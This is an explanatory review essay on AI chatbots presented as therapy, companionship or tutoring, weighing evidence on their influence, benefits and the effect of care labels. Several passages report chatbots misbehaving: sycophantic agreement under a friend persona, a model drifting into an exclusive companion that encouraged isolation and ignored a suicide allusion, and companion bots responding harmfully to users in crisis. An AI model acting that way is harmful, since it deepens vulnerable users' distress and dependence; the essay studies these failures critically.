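# Therapeutic framing and AI influence on human thought

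## The claim and the systems it concerns

Therapeutic framing means presenting software as care, emotional support or help with learning, and giving that as the reason people and institutions should accept it. Companies now offer many conversational AI systems this way, including chatbots that act as friends or partners, chatbots for anxiety and low mood, and tutors for schoolchildren. People tell these systems private things, take their advice and come back the next day. One worry is that people accept these products because they offer care, and that the products can then shape how people think, whether or not the maker intended it.

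Suppose a person types that their sister missed their birthday because the family has never cared about them. They could be writing to a therapy app, a companion app or a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and the same language model could be running behind all three. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model's replies change with the role it is given. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered 2,991 posts from Reddit forums where people vent or ask for advice. It answered each post three times: once with no role, once with an instruction that it was a close friend of the writer, and once with an instruction that it was a licensed therapist and the writer its client. Two other language models then scored every reply on how much it comforted the writer, offered another way of seeing the situation, and agreed with the writer's account of who was to blame.

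Both roles produced more comfort than the model with no assigned role. The model also agreed more and offered fewer alternative readings when playing a friend, and did the reverse when playing a therapist. In the birthday case, it is therefore more likely to agree that the family never cared when playing a friend, and more likely to ask what else might have kept the sister away when playing a therapist. Lay raters found the two roles about equally helpful, and their majority vote identified only 60% of the endorsements that both clinically trained annotators had marked. The experiment covers only first replies, and its one-sentence roles lack the memory, design and marketing of a product.

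### Three kinds of product

All of these systems descend from ELIZA, a program that the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist of the school that mostly repeats clients' words back to them. The program looked for keywords, turned "my" into "your" and fitted the result into a stock question. Weizenbaum had not expected people to confide in it. His own secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, even though she had watched him work on it for months and knew exactly what it was. Some psychiatrists began to talk of automated treatment, and in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do some jobs, including therapy, even if they could.

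Mental-health chatbots took up the therapist's role in earnest half a century later. The psychologist Alison Darcy launched Woebot in 2017. It led users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that teaches people to test their gloomy interpretations. Human writers composed its lines in advance and software chose among them. Such a script limits how much a bot can help or harm a person. Wysa, a rival, combined conversation with structured exercises. Woebot's maker closed the app in 2025. By then, newer products such as Therabot were generating their own sentences, and researchers had begun testing them in clinical trials.

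AI companions come from a different industry. Replika, which offered anyone a chatbot confidant, opened to the public in 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier made a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. Character.AI, an entertainment site founded by two former Google engineers in 2021, lets users write characters, including therapists, and publish them for others to talk to. Palmer and Schwan (2025) report in *Digital Mental Health Tools and AI Therapy Chatbots* that by January 2024 the site hosted 475 bots with words like "therapist" or "psychologist" in their descriptions, and that one called "Psychologist" had received more than 18 million messages since November 2023.

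Tutoring software is offered as a way to learn rather than to find relief, and a school often adopts it on the pupil's behalf. The University of Illinois ran computer lessons on its PLATO system in the 1960s. In the 1980s, John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University built the first cognitive tutors, programs that estimate what a learner knows and use that estimate to choose the next step. Recent tutors, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, use a language model to converse with the learner.

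### How a language model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply ends. If *c* is the text the model is given before it replies, and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the reply, the probability of the whole reply is P(*y*₁ | *c*) × P(*y*₂ | *c*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *c*, *y*₁, *y*₂), and so on to the last token. Developers first train the model to predict huge amounts of existing text. Then they adjust it, often by having people compare replies and rewarding the kind they prefer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes a growing share of recent progress to work done after that initial training.

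The trained model normally stays fixed while a person chats with it, but its replies can still fit that person closely because of changes in *c*. It holds the company's hidden instructions (the system prompt, where an operator might write that the model is a warm friend called Anna), the conversation so far, and sometimes notes on earlier conversations. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, gave a chatbot a memory this way. A second model summarised each day's talk, and the researchers added the summaries to the prompt.

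A conversation can also shift a model's replies away from the role its company chose. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a chat in which a user confided a traumatic experience to Qwen 3 32B, an open model. The model gradually went from replying as an assistant to replying as the user's only companion. It encouraged the user's withdrawal from other people and did not address a possible allusion to suicide.

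### What access to cognition means

A system has access to a person's cognition when the person discloses thoughts to it, it can change the person's beliefs, and the person keeps returning to it. People confide in diaries, but a diary does not reply, and a book can change a reader's mind without the reader disclosing anything to it. When all three conditions hold, each reply can build on what the person has disclosed, and the system will have further chances to influence the person. Good therapists and close friends also have this kind of access, so it is not harmful in itself, but it is one reason therapists have duties that booksellers do not.

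The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives an example of each part. About 2,000 UK adults talked with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had altered the model's internal activity to make some versions relationship-seeking and others relationship-avoiding. On disclosure, participants, including the half told to discuss government policy, rated their comfort in sharing personal thoughts at 68 out of 100 on average. On belief, those who talked to the relationship-seeking versions scored about 5 points higher than those who talked to the avoidant ones, on a 100-point scale, for the view that AI systems really are conscious. On returning, sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by about 2 points a week, and 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye.

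These shifts are modest, and because the researchers paid people to come back, sadness and goodbyes are only indirect measures of the wish to return. Character.AI's users return of their own accord. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that when the service went down, posts on a Reddit forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual hourly number, and many posters reported anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. But the people who post during an outage are the ones who mind it most.

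### The argument in four premises

The worry about therapeutic framing can be set out as an argument:

1. A label of care lowers people's guard and the barriers that institutions put up.
2. Once admitted, the system can change beliefs and create dependence.
3. These abilities belong to the model, not to the label.
4. Oversight attaches to the label.

Therefore safeguards should attach to the ability.

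A label of care might plausibly work on institutions, because there is a serious case for admitting these products. Palmer and Schwan cite estimates that mental health providers in the United States meet 26.4% of the population's needs and that about half of US counties have no provider. Software costs little, needs no appointment and spares people embarrassment. An experiment could settle whether the label also leads people to disclose more, by offering them the same chatbot under different descriptions and measuring what they disclose. If they confide just as much when it is described as a search tool, premise 1 fails for individuals. It fails for institutions if schools and clinics admit software because it is cheap, whatever its makers call it.

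Premise 2 would fail if the changes in belief proved trivial or faded within days. A person depends on a chatbot, rather than just using it often, when they keep using it although it no longer helps, when an interruption distresses them, or when it crowds out other people and activities. If heavy users had been just as lonely and attached before they started, the chatbot would not have created their loneliness or attachment.

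The natural test of premise 3 is to keep the model fixed and change only the label, and the evidence so far is mixed. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations between simulated users in suicidal crisis and publicly available chatbots. One Character.AI model played three characters, and the share of conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour was 92.5% for the therapist, 86.7% for a bully and 85.0% for the best friend. For Replika, the other companion product, it was 76.7%. General-purpose assistants did better as a group but varied widely: 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 16.7% for GPT-5.5, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.5% for Grok 4.3. The type of product was therefore not enough to judge a chatbot's safety. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) supports this, reporting that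 commercial therapy bots encouraged delusions and missed crises, and that their underlying models also did poorly.

Yet a single sentence changed how often GPT-5.6 took the writer's side in the experiment by Chi and colleagues. The results are consistent if we separate the label a customer reads from the instructions the model receives, because the model's input includes the system prompt but not the app-store page. Liao and colleagues could not tell whether the failures they recorded came from prompts, training or product design, and since a language model did the scoring, small gaps between products deserve little weight. Premise 3 is defensible if it attributes the ability to the whole system as the company runs it, including its instructions and memory, but not to the marketing. Even this version would need qualifying if people gave the same words more weight when they believed a therapist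 had written them, because part of the influence would then come from the label.

Premise 4 rests mainly on medical-device law, which applies to products based on their intended use, roughly what the maker says or shows they are for. The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, wrote on 23 November in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) that some of the chatbots people use for support "may have medical purposes" and fall under device rules, while others may not. The premise would be weaker if consumer, product-liability or data-protection law already applied with similar force to assistants that aren't labelled as therapy. It would also be weaker if products openly labelled as therapy escaped review too, because oversight would then cover very little.

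The conclusion does not depend on premise 1. If a system can change beliefs and create dependence, and regulators look only at what its maker calls it, there is a gap in protection regardless of how the person came to use it. The conclusion also assumes, without support from any of the premises, that somebody can measure this ability well enough to write a rule around it and that the rule would not deprive people of help they value.

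### Most users never chose a care product

Most people who seek support from AI use general-purpose assistants, which nobody offered them as care, and this is an early difficulty for the claim. The MHRA announcement reports that 37% of adults have used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, citing only "recent research". The number and wording match a poll of 2,000 UK adults aged 16 and over that Censuswide carried out between 27 October and 3 November 2025, published in Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support*. If that is the source, the figure was a year old when the regulator used it. It combines people who answered "regularly" with those who answered "occasionally". In the same poll, 66% reported using general-purpose chatbots and 29% reported using ones specific to mental health.

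In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues asked a somewhat different question, about using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support over the past year. Of 2,028 UK adults, 33% had used it for one of these, 8% weekly and 4% daily. Among those who reported any such use, 68% had used general-purpose AI and 5% had used products designed for companionship, with several answers allowed. These are roughly 22% and under 2% of all the adults surveyed. The paper's wording makes it easy to mistake the 68% and 5% for shares of the whole sample, but AISI states the base in its presentation of the same survey. The respondents had also just signed up for a study of talking to AI, so they were probably keener on it than UK adults generally.

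The totals depend heavily on how the question is worded. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports that 31% of regular users of language models surveyed in December 2025 used them for personal and emotional support, defined to include help with decisions. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports a similar share among adult users of generative AI, rising to almost half of those in severe distress. In a YouGov survey cited in Gifford's *Why are we turning to AI for mental health support?* (2026), 59% of UK adults said they would never use a chatbot "to talk about their mental health". When Censuswide asked about using AI to "support" mental health in future, only 37% said they would not consider it. In Germany, according to EAAD's *One in three younger people with depression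 uses AI*, 65% of people aged 16 to 39 had discussed their own mental health with one of the major chatbots, and ChatGPT was by far the most common choice. Where pollsters asked which product people used, general assistants were much more common than other products.

Many of these people described their troubles to a tool they already had open for something else. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for support. Most were already in clinical care. Participants' most common reason for using AI was that they did not want to burden other people. In the UK, Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) reports that 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year did so instead of seeking formal support. Of that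 group, 31% preferred AI and 18% could not get formal support. BACP's *Young people turning to AI as loneliness takes toll on mental health* reports that 46% of 16 to 24-year-olds polled said they had used AI instead of speaking to a real person. None of these reasons depends on a company having described its product as care.

A defender of premise 1 can answer that people supply the framing themselves. They treat ChatGPT as a friend or a therapist without prompting from OpenAI, and its patient manner makes this easy. That may well be right, but then a rule about what companies may call their products would leave most of the framing untouched. The usage figures are evidence against the claim that AI gains access to people's thinking through the label. They also make it harder to defend safeguards that apply only when a company labels its product as therapy.

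## Whether the promised benefit is real

The case for allowing therapy chatbots is that many people cannot get care and that chatbots help. The first part is easy to establish. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that roughly one in eight people worldwide has a mental illness and that only a fraction of those who need care receive it. In a 2022 study of 84 countries, Moitra and colleagues estimated that 33% of people with major depression in high-income countries used mental health services, compared with 8% in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Only 23% and 3%, respectively, got treatment that met a minimum standard. The United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). People who do reach a service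 may still wait. The head of a British mental health trust told the BBC that waits for psychological therapy now exceeded a year, as reported in The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

With so much unmet need, even a treatment that helped only a little would be worth having. It is harder to say whether chatbots work, because the answer depends on what researchers compare them with.

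### Why the comparison group matters

Depression and anxiety come and go, and people tend to join a study when they feel bad, so many would improve over the next month without any treatment. Researchers therefore assign people at random to a chatbot or to something else, and compare the groups' average symptom scores at the end.

If the comparison group goes on a waiting list, the trial shows whether getting the chatbot now is better than getting nothing yet, which is what a clinic with nothing else to offer needs to know. But the chatbot group also gets attention, reminders and the hope of feeling better, while people on the waiting list know they are missing out. Giving the comparison group a self-help book or a different chatbot removes some of these differences and comes closer to measuring what the product itself adds. A comparison with a therapist shows whether software could take over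 some of a therapist's work, although a chatbot can also do better because the therapy was poor.

Small trials in young people suggest how much the choice of comparison group can matter. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* lists one trial in which a chatbot beat a waiting list on depression by 0.98 standard deviations (the usual spread of scores in a group) and another in which Woebot beat an e-book by 0.44. The trials tested different chatbots on different people, so the comparison group may explain only part of the gap.

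*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* found that, among university students, chatbots had an average advantage of 0.41 SD on depression over inactive or low-intensity alternatives, based on three comparisons. Two further comparisons tested MYLO, a chatbot that asks questions to help people think through a problem, against ELIZA, Weizenbaum's chatbot from the 1960s. MYLO had no reliable advantage, but the result was too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage for MYLO or a large one for ELIZA.

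### The Therabot trial

Therabot was the first generative therapy chatbot to be tested in a randomised trial. A team at Dartmouth College built it and trained it on therapy dialogues written with expert help. The team recruited 210 adults across the United States with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them the app for four weeks with daily prompts to use it, then left it available for four more weeks without prompts. The other 104 were put on a waiting list. Dartmouth reports that over the eight weeks, symptoms in the Therabot group fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for generalised anxiety, while concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% in those at risk of eating disorders.

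Those percentages measure change since the start, so they include whatever improvement would have happened anyway. The PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, asks about nine symptoms and gives a score from 0 to 27. According to The Mental Elf, Therabot users improved by 7.93 points over the eight weeks, while people on the waiting list improved by 4.22, more than half as much. The remaining difference of 3.7 points is still substantial for an average, since clinicians usually count a fall of 5 points in one person as meaningful. The difference in anxiety between the two groups was also large, at 0.79 standard deviations after eight weeks.

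The design cannot show what caused the gap. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who answer an advertisement for AI therapy are probably more inclined than most to benefit from it. About 27% of participants were receiving other treatment. Nicholas Jacobson, the senior researcher, called the results comparable to gold-standard cognitive therapy, but no participant was assigned to a therapist, so the comparison relies on patients in other studies. A simpler program that sent the same daily prompts might have had much of the same effect. CTBH, the Dartmouth centre where Jacobson works, lists an active comparison group among the next steps for research.

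Staff supervised Therabot throughout the trial, reading its replies after it sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. A company that drops this supervision cannot assume that the trial's results, or its safety record, still apply.

### The average effect across trials

Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative AI in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. A meta-analysis combines the results of separate trials into a weighted average. Trials use different questionnaires, so the analysts first convert each result to a common unit, here Hedges g:

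g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD, where J = 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)

M₁ and M₂ are the average scores of the chatbot group and the comparison group, SD is the spread of scores within the groups, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in each group. J corrects for the tendency to overestimate effects in small trials. It reduces the result by about 4% in a trial of 20 people and by less than half a percent in a trial of 200. A negative g means fewer symptoms in the chatbot group.

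For depression, the pooled g was −0.21. On the PHQ-9, where the SD is often about 5, that is roughly one point. A person's score could drop by one point if they felt hopeless on "several days" in the past fortnight instead of "more than half the days". If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user ends up with fewer symptoms than 58% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no effect. If a third of the comparison group recovers, a shift of 0.21 SD would mean that about 41% of chatbot users recover, or eight more per hundred people. The average does not show how the benefit is spread, so some users may improve by much more than one point and others may get worse.

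Even this modest figure is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.41 to −0.02, and a more cautious method gives −0.46 to 0.04, which includes zero. The estimate for anxiety was −0.14, and its interval also includes zero. Yesil reports that 14 of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias and only two had a low risk. Few trials followed people beyond three months, and most provided little information about safety. I², which estimates the share of variation between trial results that is not due to chance, was 63%, so one average may not describe every product well.

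Other reviews give larger numbers for depression. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health*, which covered research up to May 2023, found an advantage of 0.64 SD, but its interval ran from 0.17 to 1.12 and so overlaps with the newer estimate. An 18-trial analysis described in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* found 0.26 for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten studies of chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy and found about 0.40 for depression and no effect on anxiety. It isn't surprising that the reviews disagree, since they cover different mixtures of scripted and generative chatbots. Together, they most plausibly show a small short-term benefit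 for depression. The evidence that language models provide more of this benefit than scripts is much weaker, since the generative chatbots in the 20-trial analysis held people's interest better but didn't clearly improve symptoms more.

### A chatbot against group therapy

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (*JAMA Network Open*, April 2026), reports the most favourable recent result, from an Israeli study of 995 distressed university students. The study assigned students to use Kai, a chatbot that works inside ordinary messaging apps, for 12 weeks, to attend group therapy, or to join a waiting list. At the end, Kai users scored 2.17 points lower on anxiety than students in group therapy and 2.15 points lower than those on the waiting list. They also scored 1.99 points lower on depression than the waiting list, but post-traumatic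 stress did not differ between the groups.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, gives average scores for 977 students in what appears to be the same trial. The anxiety scale runs from 0 to 21, and higher scores mean worse anxiety.

| Group | Start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
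| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

Kai users improved by about one point, and both other groups got worse by slightly more than that, so over half of Kai's advantage comes from the other students' decline. The group therapy was a weak comparison for anxiety, since students who received it did no better than those who received nothing. A psychologist led it in weekly sessions of about 20 people, which is a lot for group therapy, while Kai was available at any hour.

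Anat Shoshani, who led the research, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, she advised caution about the comparison with group therapy, because the trial ran during a long period of stress in Israel when a weekly meeting may not have been enough. The second paper describes the trial as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers publicly fixed their plan in advance, but it dates the registration to 12 May 2025, a month after data collection began.

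Kai's most favourable result came from students who started with anxiety above the usual clinical cut-off. After 12 weeks, 56.5% of those using Kai had dropped below it, compared with 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waiting list. The waiting-list figure is strikingly low for a condition that often eases without treatment. On the same waiting list, 54% of students who started above the cut-off for post-traumatic stress fell below it. An independent team should repeat the trial in calmer conditions before anyone treats the anxiety result as typical.

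### Longer trials and ordinary patients

A year-long trial in the United States found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers enrolled 400 people from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half received access to a generative chatbot about maternal health, and half received a children's book each month. After 12 months, the chatbot group scored 0.10 points higher on anxiety and 0.23 points lower on depression, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

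The interval for depression runs from 1.05 points in the chatbot's favour to 0.59 against it. That makes a benefit as large as Therabot's very unlikely for this group, though the one-point average from the meta-analysis falls just inside the interval. The trial did not select people for distress, so many had little room to improve, and a maternal health chatbot is not a course of therapy. Participants who used the chatbot more reported higher anxiety, possibly because anxious people had more questions. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a pilot with 30 participants, had also found no greater improvement with a chatbot than with a book club.

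*Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* tested the chatbot Wysa with people waiting for talking therapy at a London NHS trust, the kind of patients the argument from unmet need is about. The researchers invited 625 patients, and 99 agreed to take part. They assigned 76 to either Wysa or the ordinary wait, then lost touch with 30 of them. Depression scores changed by 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without. With so few people left, the trial could have missed a useful effect. The low take-up also matters, because a chatbot cannot shorten the queue for people who decline it, although some of them may have been put off by the research rather than the app.

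Durability is a problem across the field. *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* cites a meta-analysis of 32 trials with 6,089 participants in which short-term improvements did not consistently last. The evidence is thinnest for the products that most people use. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Leung, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models in mental health care. Only seven collected new data from live use or interviews. The others tested models on invented cases or old records, and many were about diagnosis, so they provide little evidence about whether a person feels better after months of talking to ChatGPT.

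### Companions and loneliness

Companion apps promise company more than treatment, so it is fairer to test them on loneliness than on depression. In a series of experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after their daily conversations. The relief depended especially on whether the chatbot made them feel heard.

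Longer studies have not shown that this momentary relief makes people less lonely over time. In a 2025 trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and were assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less. They chose how much to use it, though, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial by Kirk and colleagues gives firmer evidence because it used random assignment, and it found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health from a month of regular conversation.

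Lonely people may still benefit from a chatbot in other ways. In the Israeli trial, the loneliest students spent about 124 minutes a week with Kai, twice as long as the least lonely, and their anxiety improved more. Shoshani and colleagues did not report whether their loneliness fell. Such heavy users are ideal customers for the maker, but their use could mean either that Kai was helping the people who needed it most or that it was replacing company. We can't tell which from minutes of use alone.

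### Is some help better than none?

The argument for wide access is strongest for people who would otherwise get no help. Someone who panics at midnight, lives hours from a clinic and cannot pay for therapy loses little by trying a chatbot. If the pooled estimate is right, and a third of such people would recover anyway, chatbots would produce about 80,000 extra recoveries per million users, at very little cost per person. Chatbots may also keep people who would abandon a workbook. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* cites dropout of up to 96% from digital programmes without human guidance, whereas 61% of Kai's users were still active in the twelfth week.

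But no help at all is often the wrong comparison for a chatbot. Guided online therapy, in which people work through written lessons and get feedback from a human, does about as well as face-to-face treatment, according to a meta-analysis cited in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*. It takes far less staff time than weekly sessions. In Mind's survey, only a minority of the people who used a chatbot instead of formal support did so because they couldn't get that support. The others benefit only if the chatbot helps them more than formal support would have.

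The main argument against wide access is that chatbots help a little, but this doesn't justify unlimited influence. The trials mostly tested weeks of use, often with exercises and clinicians on call. A companion app offers a relationship with no planned end, and its maker may earn more the longer it lasts. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial with Jacobson, described the difficulty this way: "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back". An average improvement of one point on a depression scale is a reason to offer people the exercises, but a poor reason to let the same system advise them on their marriage, remember their secrets and keep them talking every night, unless those features turn out to cause the improvement.

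Trials are also too small to rule out rare harm. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events in the Israeli study, which had 336 people in the chatbot group. When no such event occurs among *n* people, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 336 people, that is nearly 1%, or about 9,000 per million users. The true rate may be far lower, but a trial of this size cannot show that.

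Better data could settle much of this dispute. Researchers could compare a generative chatbot with a scripted one and with guided online therapy, follow people for a year, and record how often they see friends or seek other care. They could also remove memory or open-ended chat from some versions to see whether the benefit remains. Large registries could count rare harms. These data would not determine how much influence a person should accept for a given benefit. Someone with no other source of help may reasonably accept more than someone who could see a counsellor next week, and a regulator that sets one rule for both has to decide whose situation to put first.

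## What a label of care does to trust and disclosure

If the first premise is right, people should trust a chatbot more, and tell it more, when someone describes it as caring.

### One chatbot, three descriptions

Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, tested this by varying how they described an AI mental-health companion to 310 people. They told some participants that the AI had no motives, some that it cared about their wellbeing, and some that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Each participant then spent about half an hour with the companion and decided whether to recommend it to a friend. About half talked to a chatbot running on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the rest to a version of ELIZA.

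People accepted the kind description more readily than the hostile one. According to Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that the AI was caring believed it, while only 44% of those told that it was manipulative did. The paper's supplementary data give these average ratings for the GPT-3 chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Rating | Told it cared | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
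|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Effective at mental-health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Would recommend to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |

The description clearly changed how empathetic the chatbot seemed, but its effect on trust is less certain. Trust was 0.54 points higher with the caring description than with the neutral one, and 0.78 points lower with the hostile one. If the three groups were about the same size, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 0.54 about one time in ten. ELIZA, which conversed poorly, received trust ratings close to 2 whichever description people had heard.

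Zewe also describes a feedback loop in which people who believed the AI cared wrote more positively and got more positive replies. But this comparison groups people by what they believed after the conversation, so a pleasant conversation may have produced the belief. The clearest trend was among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative. Both their language and the chatbot's became more negative as they talked.

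The experiment has two larger gaps as a test of the premise. All the participants knew they were talking to a mental-health companion, so nobody used the same chatbot presented as, say, a search tool. The researchers also did not report how much people disclosed. Conversation length, the nearest measure, barely differed between the groups.

### Other evidence on labels

The premise depends on experiments that vary only a label of care, and these appear to be scarce. Several experiments have varied something close to such a label, with mixed results.

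In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 470 US adults either no video or a short one presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to credit the models with more emotional capacities, such as having intentions, though the average rose only from 1.62 to 2.15 on a 7-point scale. Yet those viewers trusted the models' outputs less than viewers of the tool video did (4.31 against 4.77). People may want different things from a companion and a tool, and the study measured trust in outputs in general. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, describing a medical program as human-like or as AI changed neither people's trust in it nor how often they took its advice.

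A label that promises a relationship can make the first disclosure harder. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), a chatbot introduced itself either as a stranger that would forget the conversation or as a lasting companion that would remember it. When it asked about feelings in the first session, people were more comfortable confiding in the stranger. When it began with factual questions, the difference in comfort disappeared, and people enjoyed the companion more and were more willing to continue. A promise of companionship may therefore do more to make people want to return than to help them disclose.

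The feeling of being cared for seems to come mostly from the chatbot's replies. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a flattering AI with 2,610 participants. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered trust, by less than 0.2 standard deviations, but people felt just as understood, validated and cared for. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), almost everyone remembered a plain notice that the chatbot was an AI, but the notice had little effect on warmth towards it. Conversation had a much larger effect in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), where participants rated the technology's empathy at 68 out of 100 after five days of friendly chat, compared with 52 after a period of journaling. Their trust in AI chatbots did not change.

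For individual users, the premise has only weak support. A label can improve first impressions of a chatbot that is already good at conversation, but none of these experiments shows that calling a chatbot caring makes people reveal more.

### The alliance between a person and a program

A caring product appears to offer what psychotherapists call a therapeutic alliance. In 1979, the psychologist Edward Bordin defined this as a bond between client and therapist, agreement on the goals of treatment, and agreement on the tasks that will achieve them. A client might like their therapist and want to get over a fear of driving, but see no point in keeping a diary of anxious thoughts. That alliance has a good bond and a shared goal, but weak agreement on tasks.

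Researchers usually measure the alliance with the Working Alliance Inventory. The short version has twelve statements, four for each part of the alliance, and the client marks from 1 to 5 how often each is true. Some of the bond statements concern the therapist's feelings, such as whether the therapist likes and appreciates the client. A large 2018 meta-analysis by Christoph Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.28 between the alliance and the outcome of therapy. This is one of the most dependable findings in the field, but the alliance accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how well clients do.

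Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, report that Therabot's users gave it an average alliance score of about 3.6. Most of the 14 studies in their review reported no alliance score. Researchers at the companies behind Wysa and Woebot have published similar figures after only a few days of use, about 3.6 overall for Wysa and 3.8 on the bond statements for Woebot. Both chatbots were scripted at the time. Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga (2026), in *A bridge, not a destination*, note that chatbots' scores are sometimes comparable to those from face-to-face therapy.

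The dispute is over what such a score means. Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga report the objection that users may be projecting a relationship onto a system that cannot take part in one. In *How digital medicine redefines the landscape of care*, Just and Elvevåg (2026) accept that the user's experience of care is real but argue that it is one-sided, because a machine cannot care back. Defenders of the scores can reply that the questionnaire has always recorded the client's view, and that clients misread human therapists too.

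The objection is convincing for the bond statements, since someone who reports that Woebot always appreciates them is either mistaken or speaking figuratively. It is weaker for goals and tasks, because a person can truthfully say that a program's exercises address the problem they want to solve. Researchers should therefore report scores for bond, goals and tasks separately instead of as a single average. Whether the bond is projected matters little for access, though, because a person who imagines that a chatbot likes them may confide in it just as freely.

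People may confide even without that belief. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?*, interviewed 21 US adults who had found a chatbot empathetic. Most were sure that the AI didn't share their feelings or care about them. They still said they told it more sensitive information than they otherwise would have, because it followed the details of their situation and offered useful help. The interviews cannot show how common this is.

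### Why people confide in machines

About half of the participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The most common reason participants gave for turning to AI was that they did not want to burden other people (62%). Many also feared being judged or misunderstood. Fewer gave practical reasons, with 31% unable to afford professional support and 29% unable to get it soon enough. When asked for their single most important reason, 49% gave one about other people's reactions or having no one to talk to, and 19% gave one about access to services.

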